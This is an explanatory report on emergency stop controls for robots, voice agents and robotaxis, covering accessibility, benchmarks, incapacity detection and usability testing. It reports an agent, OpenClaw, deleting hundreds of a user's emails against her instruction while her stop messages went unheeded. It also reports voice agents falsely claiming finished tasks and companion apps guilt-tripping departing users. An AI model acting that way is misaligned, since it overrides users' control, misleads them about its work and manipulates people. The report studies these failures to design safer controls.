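High scores on these tests do not show that a stop control is safe, because the tests were designed to study conversation. *MTR-DuplexBench* (2025) accepts any stop within two seconds, in which time that arm could move half a metre. *IHBench* (2026) tests whether an interrupted agent takes in the correction and then resumes its task at the right step. Resuming is appropriate when the agent is handling an insurance claim, but wrong after an emergency stop.

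### Whose "stop" the software recognises

The best-documented problem is dysarthria, which is slurred, uneven or slow speech caused by nerve or muscle damage. It is common after strokes and in conditions that also make buttons hard to press. Researchers measure speech recognition by word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. According to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), studies often find rates above 30% for moderate dysarthria and above 60% for severe dysarthria.

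Speech recognition is improving for dysarthric speakers, but more slowly than for other people. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) reports that between 2008 and 2023 the lowest error rates fell to a third of their earlier level for dysarthric speakers and to a fifth for everyone else. In the contest, which used a large collection of recordings from people with speech disorders, systems from 12 of the 22 teams made fewer word errors than OpenAI's Whisper, a standard model.

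A word error rate is not the chance of missing a "stop". Picking out one known word is easier than transcribing a sentence, though a lone word also comes with no context to help. Suppose that the software does miss 60% of a user's attempts. If attempts were independent, three of them would still all fail 22% of the time:

0.6³ ≈ 0.22

They are unlikely to be independent, because the slurring that defeats the first attempt will probably defeat the next two.

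There is less evidence on other kinds of speech, so designers have to reason from similar cases. Someone who stutters may get stuck on the first sound of "stop", and software could treat the pause that follows as the end of the sentence. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested ordinary disfluency, such as hesitations, which is much milder than a stutter. Gemini Live 3.1 still gave no response in 22 scenarios. GPT-Realtime did much better, taking its turn in 96% of cases.

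Accents also affect some voice agents more than others. When Ray and colleagues added non-American accents to their retail tasks, xAI's success rate fell from 48% to 30%, while Google's fell by one percentage point. The accents were synthetic, and the results are a poor guide to how well the agents would handle the speech of someone who has been deaf from birth.

Fear also changes speech. Shouting stretches vowels and can overload a microphone. A whisper has no vibration from the vocal cords, so a speech detector may treat it as noise, and a sob can break "stop" in two. Designers can learn little about frightened speech from the barge-in tests, which mostly used calm synthetic voices. He and colleagues used one voice for every simulated user. The delays they measured, and those in the 2025 test, are best read as an agent's performance with a speaker who is easy to understand.

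A voice-only stop excludes people who cannot speak, such as Henry Evans, who could operate a robot with his head. It also fails a passenger who is too frightened to speak, or who dares not speak because the man in the next seat is threatening her. A voice stop offered alongside a button helps many people, including a blind user who would otherwise have to search for the button, a paralysed user with clear speech, and a parent holding a baby.

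If a user's button presses failed 30% of the time and their spoken stops failed 40% of the time, both would fail in 12% of emergencies, assuming the failures were independent. A stroke that weakens both the hand and the tongue makes the two failures more likely to happen together, so a user with both impairments needs a second control other than voice, such as a head or cheek switch.

A robot near someone's face could also halt at any loud sound from the user, whether a clear "stop", a slurred one or a scream. This is possible without recognising words because speech detection comes before recognition. The robot would also halt for laughter. For a robot with one regular user, the manufacturer could instead train the software on that person's "stop", recorded when they are rested and when they are tired. Making these recordings takes effort from people who may find speaking tiring, a common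 drawback of systems that adapt to one speaker.

### A small detector for one word

A small program on a device can detect the word "stop" without a large AI model or an internet connection. It cuts the incoming sound into short overlapping slices, scores each for how much it resembles "stop", and triggers when the score stays above a threshold. It can respond within a fraction of a second of the word's end. Because it detects the word without interpreting what the speaker means, "don't stop" and "bus stop" will also trigger it.

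Lowering the detector's threshold catches more slurred and whispered stops, but it also causes more false activations from television. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a television is on for five hours a day, its programmes contain "stop" or something like it six times an hour, and the detector accepts half of these. That produces 15 false activations a day, and somebody will soon switch the detector off. If the detector can trigger only while the robot's arm is moving, and the arm moves for half an hour of those five hours, the figure falls to 1.5. The same restriction reduces false activations for any machine that is mostly idle.

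Other ways to reduce false alarms would make the robot harder to stop. Requiring "robot, stop" would cut false alarms from the television, but a visitor will not know the phrase, and a frightened resident may not remember it. If the robot accepted only the owner's voice, visitors could not stop it, and the owner might not be able to either, because fear changes a voice.

*Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) points out that tests with a single user cannot show whether an agent can tell who is speaking or what that person is allowed to do. This gap is serious for commands that start something, but it matters much less for a stop command, where the safer rule is to obey anyone. Under that rule, a prankster or a voice on television can interrupt the machine, which is tolerable as long as restarting it is easy.

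### Silence is not cancellation

A voice agent often works in the background while it talks, so it can stop speaking without stopping the task. In the Qwen voice agent that *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes, talking over the agent ends only the current reply. Cancelling a task requires an explicit control signal, followed by confirmation from the software running the task. This is sound engineering, but a user who shouts "stop" and hears silence will naturally assume that the task has stopped too.

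He and colleagues tested this with a simulated user that gave each agent five tasks and withdrew one while the work was under way. Each agent faced 20 such cases.

| Agent | Average time to fall silent when interrupted | Left the withdrawn task out of its report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 2 | 1.07 seconds | 95% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 1.15 seconds | 90% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 1.69 seconds | 85% |
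| Gemini 3.8 Live | 2.38 seconds | 90% |
| GPT Live 1.0 | 2.53 seconds | 40% |

The last column overstates the agents' success. An agent passed if it did not mention the result of the withdrawn task, so one that paid a bill without mentioning it would have passed. The tools were mock-ups and could not pay real bills.

Few researchers check what happened outside the conversation. Negi and colleagues found that only 13 of 91 evaluations looked at the state of an outside system or at a record of the actions taken. They examined three published reports on voice agents more closely, and none measured the state of the task after an interruption. *Voice Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that interruption tests show more clearly whether a system stopped talking than whether it changed what it was doing. There is therefore almost no evidence on how often a spoken "stop" prevents a payment.

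Timing is part of the difficulty. Suppose a user says "stop" one second before the agent submits a payment, and the agent takes as long to cancel as it does to stop talking. The fastest agent in the table would cancel 0.07 seconds too late, and the slowest about a second and a half too late. If each agent held every payment for five seconds before submitting it, both would cancel in time.

*RASSG* (2026) addresses the problem that some tools can be cancelled only within a fixed window. It also describes an earlier system that delays sensitive actions until the user confirms them. A short hold is easier on the user, who doesn't have to do anything. Hardly anyone would notice a five-second delay to a message, but a call for an ambulance should go through immediately.

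When a user says just "stop", the agent should stop both speaking and working on the task, since a user who only wanted quiet can ask it to carry on. Stopping can leave a task half done. For example, an agent changing a flight may have cancelled the old ticket but not yet bought the new one. It should still stop, then tell the user exactly what it has and hasn't done, because finishing the task without permission would make the stop control meaningless.

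That report has to come from the airline's or the bank's system, not from the model, because an agent that falsely reports completing a task could also falsely report cancelling one. In one of the conversations that Ray and colleagues studied, an agent told a customer that it had updated a shipping address when it hadn't. In a study by He and colleagues, Grok and Gemini announced results for tasks that were still running.

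### The inbox that OpenClaw kept deleting

Typed commands don't depend on a microphone or speech recogniser, but an agent can still misinterpret them. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, lost control of OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on her computer and took instructions through a chat app. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the chat.

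Yue had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real one was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation to make room, and in doing so it lost her instruction to wait. It began deleting. According to the screenshot, she wrote:

- At 6:00, "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing"
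- At 6:01, "Do not do that"
- At 6:02, "Stop don't do anything"
- At 6:03, "STOP OPENCLAW"

The agent kept running commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, "like I was defusing a bomb". She later told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed every process on the machine, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. By then it had removed hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

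People often tell this as the story of an AI that defied its owner, but OpenClaw's code suggests that Yue's messages never triggered its stop control. OpenClaw already had a stop that bypassed the model. A copy of the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that, until then, the stop responded only to the command "/stop" and to six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The word had to be the whole message, so "stop" would have worked but "STOP OPENCLAW" would not. Yue does not say which version she had, but it seems likely that it was from before the change. If so, all four of her messages went to the model as ordinary conversation.

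OpenClaw's developers quickly expanded the list of stop phrases. According to the release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026), they added "stop openclaw", "please stop", "do not do that" and stop words in other languages, and allowed exclamation marks at the end. Three of Yue's four messages would now work. But the phrase must still stand alone, so "stop, you're deleting everything" would presumably still go to the model. A list like this covers the words used in the last accident, but frightened people will keep using new ones.

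OpenClaw's current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, shows that two other weaknesses remain. By default, any other message sent during a task only "steers" the agent, at the next point where the model pauses to decide what to do. To end a program that the agent has started in the background, the user has to ask the agent to end it, so stopping the program depends on the same agent that needs to be stopped.

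Yue is an expert who could see what was happening and run to the computer. A wheelchair user whose computer was upstairs would have lost much more email.

### Why the stop should bypass the model

A stop message that the model must interpret can fail in ways that a switch cannot. The message may wait in a queue while a long command runs. The model may treat it as a comment, or weigh it against an earlier instruction to finish the job. Worst of all, the fault that makes the stop necessary may be in the model itself, as it was when Yue's agent lost her instruction, and stopping then depends on the faulty model.

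A separate stop channel avoids this because ordinary software, outside the model, receives the command and acts on it. *VoiceChat-TTS* (2026) offers some experimental support from speech generation. Its model had learned to fall silent when interrupted, and did so fairly reliably. When software forced the silence instead, the system followed interruptions more strictly and much less speech continued afterwards. The experiment only covered silencing speech, but the same reasoning applies to stopping a payment.

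Products have begun to include such channels, with varying success:

- Slack, the workplace chat service, shows a stop button while an agent is working. Pressing it only sends a signal, according to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*, and the agent's developer has to write the code that halts the work and tells the user. If the developer has not signed up for the signal, users see a loading symbol that they cannot click.
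- Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* lists exact words beginning with an exclamation mark, which trigger fixed actions such as restarting a stuck session. The model does not interpret them. Users do have to remember the exclamation mark.
- A small project, GoClaw, lets users choose their own panic phrases. Its help page, GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, lists network requests already in progress among the limitations.

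A button on the screen is the best of these for most people, because they don't have to remember or say an exact phrase. Pressing it should end the model's turn, kill any programs the agent has started, and withdraw the agent's access to the user's email or bank account, so that a forgotten background task can't use either. A small detector for the spoken "stop" can trigger the same shutdown, while the model continues to handle softer requests such as "hang on a minute".

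### Leaving a conversation that has become distressing

Some people need to stop a voice agent because of what it is saying. On a phone call this is easy, since hanging up works regardless of how the agent responds. Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, are harder to leave. Users can close the app, but some say goodbye first, which prompts the model to reply.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye in about 12% to 23% of conversations on three chatbot platforms, and more often in long ones. They then sent 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps. The apps answered 37% of them with a manipulative message, such as a guilt trip ("You're leaving already?") or a hint at a secret the user could learn by staying.

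In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased how much people did after saying goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The replies also made them more likely to say they would give up the app.

The study did not focus on distress. The researchers had another AI model write the users' side of the 1,200 short, casual conversations, and they did not choose the adults in the experiments for being upset. A lonely person in tears might find a guilt-tripping reply much harder to resist, or might quit abruptly.

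When the user presses the exit control or says "end the call", ordinary software should bypass the model and close the session before the model can generate another word or argue against leaving. The software could leave a fixed message on the screen with the number of a crisis line, since some people who leave in distress still need help. This control matters more on a smart speaker or robot than on a phone, because there is no app to close and a robot may be able to follow the user into the next room.

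China may soon require something similar for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids that work closely with people, including in elderly care and childcare. Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the robots would need a one-touch control for their emotional mode. They would also have to identify themselves as robots and must not encourage emotional dependence. The ministry is taking public comments from 3 to 9 December, so the text may change.

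The proposed switch would turn off the robot's simulated feelings, but the robot could keep talking and moving, so the switch is not a stop control in the usual sense. A resident who is frightened of the robot needs it to stop and back away, not just speak in a cooler tone. A resident who cannot reach the robot could not use a one-touch switch, so the rule would be better if it also required the robot to accept a spoken command.

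Switching off the emotions could upset people. De Freitas and colleagues write that when the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, users described something like grief. Those users had not chosen the change. Someone who presses a switch normally has, but a care home resident with dementia may press it by accident and find that a robot they think of as a friend now seems cold. The robot should say plainly what has changed and how to change it back.

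It is unclear whether an exit control makes distressed people feel better. The experiments on farewells compared one reply with another, and no participant had an exit button. The results give good reason to end the conversation without a final reply from the model, and the user loses nothing without that reply. They do not show that someone in distress would remember the button, use it in time, or be better off alone afterwards.

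## When the person cannot act at all

A passenger who is unconscious, having a seizure or fast asleep cannot press a button, speak or deliberately let go of anything. Someone frozen with fear, or too confused to know that a stop control exists, may do nothing even while awake. The machine or another person then has to trigger the stop, often with no evidence except that the user has gone quiet, which healthy people also do when they are reading, wearing headphones or asleep.

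### Vigilance devices on trains

Railways have long used release-to-stop pedals, which halt a train if the driver's foot slips off, but a collapsed driver can hold the pedal down. In 2003, a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, apparently had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs kept the pedal pressed. The train derailed on a bend, killing him and six passengers.

A vigilance device requires repeated action from the driver instead of steady pressure. On many German trains, the driver must briefly release a pedal or button at least every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a lamp lights, a horn sounds about 2.5 seconds later, and the train brakes after another 2.5 seconds. At 100 kilometres per hour, the train can travel almost a kilometre between the driver's last response and the start of braking.

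American rules set the interval in seconds at 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, so a driver at 60 miles per hour has 40 seconds. Ordinary use of the controls, such as the throttle or horn, also counts as a response, so a busy driver seldom hears the alarm.

A train driver can usually clear a false alarm with one press, which is why railways can check on drivers so often. The main weakness is that a drowsy driver can respond out of habit without being alert. A feeding robot could use the same principle without extra prompts by requiring a new command for each spoonful, so that a user who faints will not have another one pushed towards their mouth.

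### Drivers who pass out

Some cars drive themselves on motorways while a driver sits ready to take over. Under United Nations rules, such a car must keep checking for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it has not found at least two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds, it warns the driver. Within another 15 seconds, it demands that the driver take over. If the driver does not respond within ten seconds of that demand, the car can begin to stop by itself.

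The whole process can take about 55 seconds, during which a car at 29 metres per second (65 miles per hour) travels 1.6 kilometres. The car is still steering and braking itself, so the delay mainly endangers the driver's health. The same wait would be far more dangerous in an ordinary car, where a slumped driver may be leaning on the accelerator. Systems for ordinary cars typically detect a lack of steering, sound warnings, and then slow the car to a halt with its hazard lights on.

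These methods don't transfer easily to passengers. A driver has to be awake, so closed eyes are a reason to stop the car whatever the cause, but a robotaxi passenger with closed eyes may just be asleep.

### Sleeping robotaxi passengers

Firefighters opened the door of a Waymo in Los Angeles and woke Ditto Kasendar nearly an hour after his six-minute ride had ended. Carlson and Lung (2026) report in *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* that a remote Waymo assistant had repeatedly tried to rouse him through the car's speakers before calling 911. Austin, Texas, recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there. Police and firefighters there call them "sleepers".

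Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that Austin officials put the number of such incidents in San Francisco at 250 in 2025. San Francisco would not release its own figure, and the companies do not publish theirs. In an earlier letter, three city agencies complained of three emergency responses since December 2022 to "unresponsive" passengers in Cruise cars, all of whom were asleep, according to Popular Science's *San Francisco is pushing back against the rise of robotaxis*.

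A remote assistant first speaks to the passenger through the car's speakers and looks through the cabin cameras, then calls 911 if there is no response, as company rules often require. If the assistant cannot tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of these calls, or roughly three people out of 99, end with a trip to hospital. Some of the other calls may not have been false alarms, since a crew can treat someone on the spot. The 3% figure also leaves out passengers who fell ill without anyone noticing.

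Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, told Austin's council in April 2026 that the calls were "very resource-heavy" and could tie up crews that someone else needed. The company bears little of that burden. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, argues that companies have less incentive to solve a problem when a public service takes responsibility for it. Kasendar paid only his original eight-dollar fare, and said the response made him more likely to use Waymo.

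The hour that passed before Kasendar's rescue is as worrying as the false alarm. Someone whose heart has stopped needs help within minutes, so a service that often calls ambulances unnecessarily can still call one too late in a real emergency. Waiting longer before each call would reduce false alarms but lengthen this delay.

Better sensing could improve both. Some cars already use radar to detect the breathing of a child left inside, and an assistant could use similar radar to check whether a silent passenger is breathing normally. Suppose, using invented error rates, that this check correctly cleared 80% of the passengers who did not need hospital and wrongly cleared 5% of those who did. In 1,000 calls like Austin's, it would avoid 776 call-outs and leave one or two seriously ill people without help. Someone who has had a stroke or taken too many drugs may still be breathing, so the assistant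 should keep trying to wake a passenger even after the check has cleared them.

Remote staff also responded when a woman gave birth in a Waymo on her way to a San Francisco hospital in December 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company's support team detected "unusual activity", called her and alerted 911, but Waymo would not explain how the car knew that something was wrong. The car reached the hospital safely, which was better for her than an automatic stop at the roadside. A car that is still driving safely should respond to signs of illness by alerting a person who can choose where it goes.

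Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's transport regulator, says that support staff will call 911 if a rider needs emergency services. Its section on medical events doesn't set a time limit for deciding whether to call. A published limit would let cities judge whether the company waits too long or not long enough.

### How often to check

Suppose that a machine asks its user to respond every T minutes and sends help if there is still no answer after a further wait of w minutes. A person who collapses at a random moment will be, on average, halfway between two checks:

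average delay = T/2 + w

If T is ten minutes and w is two, help sets out seven minutes after the collapse on average and 12 minutes at worst. Suppose also that healthy users fail to answer 1% of checks because they are distracted or didn't hear. With w fixed at two minutes, the choice of T then has these effects:

| Time between checks | Average delay | Longest delay | False alarms per 1,000 hours of use |
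|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 17 minutes | 32 minutes | 20 |
| 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 12 minutes | 60 |
| 5 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 7 minutes | 120 |
| 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 300 |

Checking every five minutes instead of every ten sends help 2.5 minutes sooner but doubles the false alarms. If one user collapses in every 10,000 hours, that change adds 600 false alarms for each real collapse. Shortening the interval further saves less and less time, because the average delay can never fall below w.

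Adding a second prompt works better than checking less often. Suppose the machine checks every five minutes, repeats an unanswered question more loudly, and allows an extra minute for a reply. If nine in ten of the healthy people who missed the first prompt answer the second, false alarms fall from 120 to 12 and the average delay is 5.5 minutes, both lower than with a single prompt every ten minutes.

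A sound sleeper may miss both prompts, and passengers who have paid for a quiet ride home will resent a question every five minutes. On a short ride, a robotaxi could instead rely on sensors and check once, on arrival. A check during the ride is more justified on long trips, because an illness could go unnoticed for longer.

A person who answers a check-in may still need help. Most convulsive seizures end within a few minutes, so a check every ten minutes will often come afterwards, when the person can mumble "yes" but is too confused to get out safely. A drunk passenger or someone with dementia may also say "fine" without understanding the question. A remote worker could ask something that needs a little thought, such as where the passenger is going, though some people with dementia could not answer that even when nothing is wrong.

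The machine can stop moving long before anyone sends an ambulance. A robot arm near someone's face could halt after five seconds without a response and alert a caregiver after two minutes, because restarting the arm is much less trouble than a needless visit.

### When the user cannot hear the question or speak the answer

An assistant who speaks into a car will get no reply from a deaf passenger who is wide awake. A fire crew may then arrive at the door, or police officers may shout instructions that the passenger cannot hear.

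A deaf passenger looking out of the window could miss Waymo's on-screen message that support staff need to call, and one who sees it still needs a way to answer. Waymo's filing lists phone, chat and email for people with speech or hearing disabilities. Staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds but may take up to 24 hours to acknowledge an email, so in practice the passenger needs the chat, which requires a phone within reach and enough calm to type.

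Passengers may also be able to report an urgent need without speaking, by tapping a prompt on the car's screen. Waymo has said that pressing the 911 button in its app also sends an urgent notice to support staff. Both options help passengers who want assistance, but those who cannot speak also need an equally easy way to signal that they are fine.

Cruise, which no longer runs robotaxis, offered real-time text, which shows each letter as the other person types it. According to Cruise's *Deaf/hard-of-hearing help*, passengers had to turn on a setting, answer a phone call and tap a button before they could type. A deaf passenger who did not notice the phone ringing could not start the conversation.

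A better check would use speech, large text, flashing cabin lights and a vibrating seat or phone at the same time, and accept several kinds of answer. A passenger could tap "I'm OK" or "I need help", nod at the camera, or use the switch that already controls their communication device. Every passenger should get this check by default, because a deaf person may be riding on a hearing friend's account. A passenger who is both deaf and blind needs the vibration, and needs to have felt it before and know what it means.

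### Stop controls for bystanders

Some Japanese coaches have a button that passengers can press if the driver collapses. The coach then warns the driver and waits about three seconds before it brakes. During that time, a conscious driver can cancel a press made as a prank or by mistake.

A robotaxi has no driver to cancel a mistaken stop. People outside the car also have few ways to control it, as emergency crews found after a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a video of a Waymo stopped sideways in front of an ambulance while bystanders pleaded with it to move. A police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff. The officer took about 30 seconds to get in, and nearly a minute to switch off the self-driving system and move the car.

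At another junction, police and firefighters gave hand signals to four or five Waymos for several minutes, but the cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote staff, according to The Austin Chronicle. A crew trying to reach an unconscious passenger may depend on the same staff, so a busy phone line or a lost connection could delay treatment.

The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released* describes Tesla's instructions for rescuers. After a crash, the Cybercab should stop, unlock its doors and open a voice link to support staff, who can call 911. If it hasn't crashed, rescuers must assume that a stationary car could still drive off. They can wedge its wheels or "cage" it with obstacles its cameras can see. A passer-by is unlikely to know either method. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in Arizona, wants all companies to adopt one procedure, because a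 crew with four minutes to respond has no time to look up which car it is dealing with.

A stop control on the outside of a stationary car should let anyone keep the car from moving, but it should not unlock the doors for everyone, because a sleeping passenger is an easy target for a thief or an attacker. A remote worker could check the cameras and open the doors for someone who is trying to help, and fire crews could use a mechanical override if the connection fails.

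### Privacy, and being judged incapable

People have good reasons to object to machines that watch for signs of incapacity. Waymo says in its filing that it may use its cabin cameras in an emergency, but also to check for dirt, find lost property, enforce its rules and improve its products. A passenger who accepts the cameras for emergencies has not necessarily accepted the other uses.

Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reports that Waymo disabled a car and alerted police about two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. Many people would support that decision, but a passenger who has taken illegal drugs may hide from the camera when they most need to be seen, because a system that can call an ambulance can also call the police.

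Companies can answer part of the privacy objection by collecting less data. Radar can detect breathing without recording a face, and software in the car can check for a collapse and send pictures to a person only after detecting it. Passengers cannot easily check that a company does this, so the limits need to be set in law or open to outside inspection. No technical measure removes the trade-off, because a remote assistant who cannot see into the cabin will have to send more crews to people who are only asleep.

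Disabled people also object that these systems may mistake their ordinary behaviour for an emergency. Software could classify the involuntary movements of someone with cerebral palsy as a seizure, an autistic passenger who rocks and does not answer strangers as confused, or a person with drooping eyelids as asleep. A false alarm that other passengers experience once could happen to them every week, and a company might eventually close their accounts. Disability advocates defend the "dignity of risk", the right to take the chances other adults take without having to prove themselves fit.

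An automatic stop can work without judging the person's condition. For example, a robot arm can halt after five seconds without a command, whether the user is a drowsy student or a paralysed person. But if the paralysed user needs eight seconds to give each command, the arm will keep stopping. The time limit has to suit the slowest regular user, or each user must be able to change it.

Sending help is more intrusive than stopping, so users should have more say over it. Someone with epilepsy may know that their seizures pass quickly and prefer the machine to call their sister first, and an ambulance only after five minutes. The company could honour that choice unless the person is visibly injured or not breathing. But it could not reasonably let them switch off a stop that also protects others, such as the automatic braking of a vehicle whose driver has collapsed.

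Companies should also publish how often their systems wrongly flag disabled users, because an acceptable average can hide repeated false alarms for one passenger, such as someone paramedics wake every week. If that passenger stops using robotaxis, the company's false alarm rate will fall even though the system is no better.

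## Testing a stop control under stress

No machinery or accessibility rule requires a test with frightened or disabled people, so a team that wants one has to design it. The best models are the tests of two medical devices that untrained people use in emergencies. A public defibrillator gives an electric shock to someone in cardiac arrest. An adrenaline auto-injector is a pen that a patient or parent presses against the patient's thigh during a severe allergic reaction. Like a stop control, both devices have to work the first time for someone who may never have used them.

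### What the medical tests found

In *Accuracy in use of adrenalin auto-injectors in a simulated emergency situation*, Knibb and Morton (2015) asked 90 untrained adults to inject an actor pretending to be unconscious, while an ambulance siren played. Each person used a training version of one of three injectors, first without instructions and then with them.

| | Emerade | JEXT | EpiPen |
|---|---|---|---|
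| Succeeded without instructions | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Succeeded with instructions | 100% | 64% | 33% |
| Average time to inject | 14.7 seconds | 29.2 seconds | 33.7 seconds |

The researchers assigned the injectors at random, so the injector's design probably explains most of the difference. Many people skimmed the written instructions on the JEXT and EpiPen and missed important steps.

Training does not make up for a poor design. *Patients' ability to treat anaphylaxis using adrenaline autoinjectors* (Umasunthar, Procktor and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which mothers of children with food allergies learned to use one of two injectors. Every mother showed that she could use hers before she left. Six weeks later, in a simulated emergency, 42% of one group and 43% of the other succeeded, though the mothers still rated their confidence at about 7.5 out of 10. After a year, 108 mothers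 were given an unfamiliar injector without training. Of those who received a model that speaks its instructions, 93% succeeded, compared with 49% of those who received other models.

Favourable ratings can mislead too. In *Effects of automated external defibrillators on hands-off intervals in lay rescuers*, the defibrillators were rated highly for ease of use, but first-year medical students took about two minutes on average to start chest compressions or deliver a shock. A team should watch people use a stop control as well as ask what they think of it.

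### What the FDA expects

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and reviews tests of this kind. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (August 2026) revises guidance from 2016. The revision updated definitions and removed a model report, according to Research Collective, a human factors firm. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) says the core expectations for testing stayed the same.

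In the 2016 text, the FDA asks for at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Two groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device, or if differences between them would probably affect how they use it. The manufacturer's own employees should not normally take part. Participants should get the same training as real users, which may be none, and some time should pass between the training and the test because people forget.

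If the patients who need a medical device may also have poor sight or numb fingers, the test should include people with a range of those limits. A manufacturer that chooses not to design for them should state clearly which abilities a user needs. The same rule should apply to stop controls, because few companies would want to label a care robot as requiring good eyesight and a strong right hand.

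Most robots and driverless cars are not medical devices, so their manufacturers don't have to follow the FDA's guidance, but they can still use it as a starting point. The FDA's test is mainly meant to find design flaws, but a team testing a stop control also needs to know how often people fail to stop the machine.

### Choosing the people and the emergencies

Suppose that a team is testing the emergency stop on a wheeled robot that serves meals in a care home. Grouping people by ability, it might recruit:

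- residents who cannot see the button
- residents with weak or shaking hands
- residents who use wheelchairs
- residents with dementia
- staff and visitors who have none of these limits.

The team should recruit several people who belong in two groups, such as someone who is blind and has arthritis, because a control that works for each condition alone may fail someone who has both.

Disabled people should also help shape the test. Meinhardt, von Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Light My Way*, developed a device that helps blind and visually impaired passengers get out of a driverless car. Five people first tried three rough prototypes in a workshop. Later, 16 people compared the finished device, which combines touch, sound and light, with a version that used only sound. They sat beside a real car door, facing three screens, and went through a city scene and a country scene.

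The combined device took less mental effort to use. With sound alone, people felt less safe in the city than in the country, which a test in one quiet scene would have missed. The researchers did not put anyone under stress or test a stop control, and feeling safe does not mean a passenger would avoid a cyclist. A team could keep the car door and the two scenes, and add a fault that requires the passenger to stop the car.

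The team can choose the emergencies using a method from FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), which recommends listing every task a user performs and identifying those where an error could cause serious harm. Reports of past accidents can then supply the details of each emergency.

Each scenario needs a hazard, an ordinary activity that occupies the participant, and a deadline. For example, a resident is folding napkins when the robot's arm starts to move towards her sleeve from 75 centimetres away. At 25 centimetres per second, it arrives in three seconds. If the robot takes 0.4 seconds to halt, she has 2.6 seconds to notice, decide and press the stop control.

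The team should also include a harmless surprise, such as the robot dropping a spoon, to see whether people stop the robot needlessly. In another scenario, a visitor could see the arm pin an actor's hand, which would test whether bystanders step in.

The hazard must look real but be unable to injure anyone. The team can cover the robot's arm in foam, limit its force, and give a trained observer a separate stop control. If the observer has to stop the robot, the team records a missed activation for the participant.

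### Why only the first surprise counts

A participant who has seen the robot go wrong will watch for it to happen again. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, timed 236 new medical students using a defibrillator on a manikin. On average, the students took 81 seconds to deliver a shock the first time and 57 seconds a week later. They had attended a 15-minute lecture in between, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having done it before. For public defibrillators, the FDA advises one session per person, because a rescuer in a real emergency gets no practice run.

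A person can be truly surprised only once in a test, so a team that wants 60 results from true surprises needs 60 people. Comparing designs takes a separate group for each one. *Impact of different methods to activate the pediatric mode* (Hansen, Løfgren and colleagues, 2022), for example, gave each of 90 people one of three defibrillators.

Later trials with the same people are still useful for checking whether they can reach and press the button when they expect a fault. Someone who cannot do so then is very unlikely to manage it when surprised.

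What the team tells participants matters just as much. In *Remote synchronous usability testing of public access defibrillators during social distancing* (Currie, Harvey and colleagues, 2022), the researchers told participants that the victim was not breathing, a defibrillator lay beside the victim, and every second counted. This is reasonable for a defibrillator, because a rescuer often knows there is an emergency before reaching for one. In a test of a stop control, a similar briefing would mean participants no longer had to notice the emergency and decide to act themselves.

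The team could instead say that it is studying how people get on with the robot. It should introduce the stop control exactly as the manufacturer would to a new user, then let the robot work normally for about 20 minutes before the fault. The timing of the fault should vary, and participants should agree not to discuss the session until the study ends. Care home residents will talk to each other anyway, so the team may need to test everyone in a home on the same day or use several homes.

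Currie and colleagues also told participants that the device was under test, not the person, and that nobody would answer questions until the end. Both instructions are worth copying. They also ran the test by video with another 18 people, who told an investigator what to do. This method can show whether people understand a label, but not whether they can press a button. The video participants took a median of 73.5 seconds to get the pads in place, compared with 50 seconds in person, and 78% placed them correctly, compared with 100% in person.

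### Ways to induce stress

An unexpected fault may surprise people without frightening them much, so researchers sometimes add another source of stress. The best-known method is the Trier Social Stress Test. Participants prepare for a mock job interview for ten minutes, speak for five minutes to a panel that shows no reaction, then subtract numbers aloud for five minutes. In *Acute and delayed effects of THC on memories of stress*, the test raised distress, heart rate and the stress hormone cortisol compared with a neutral task.

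The cold pressor test is quicker. The participant holds a hand in water at 0 to 3 degrees Celsius for one to three minutes, which triggers the release of cortisol, according to *Stress and long-term memory retrieval*. A socially evaluated version adds a video camera and an observer.

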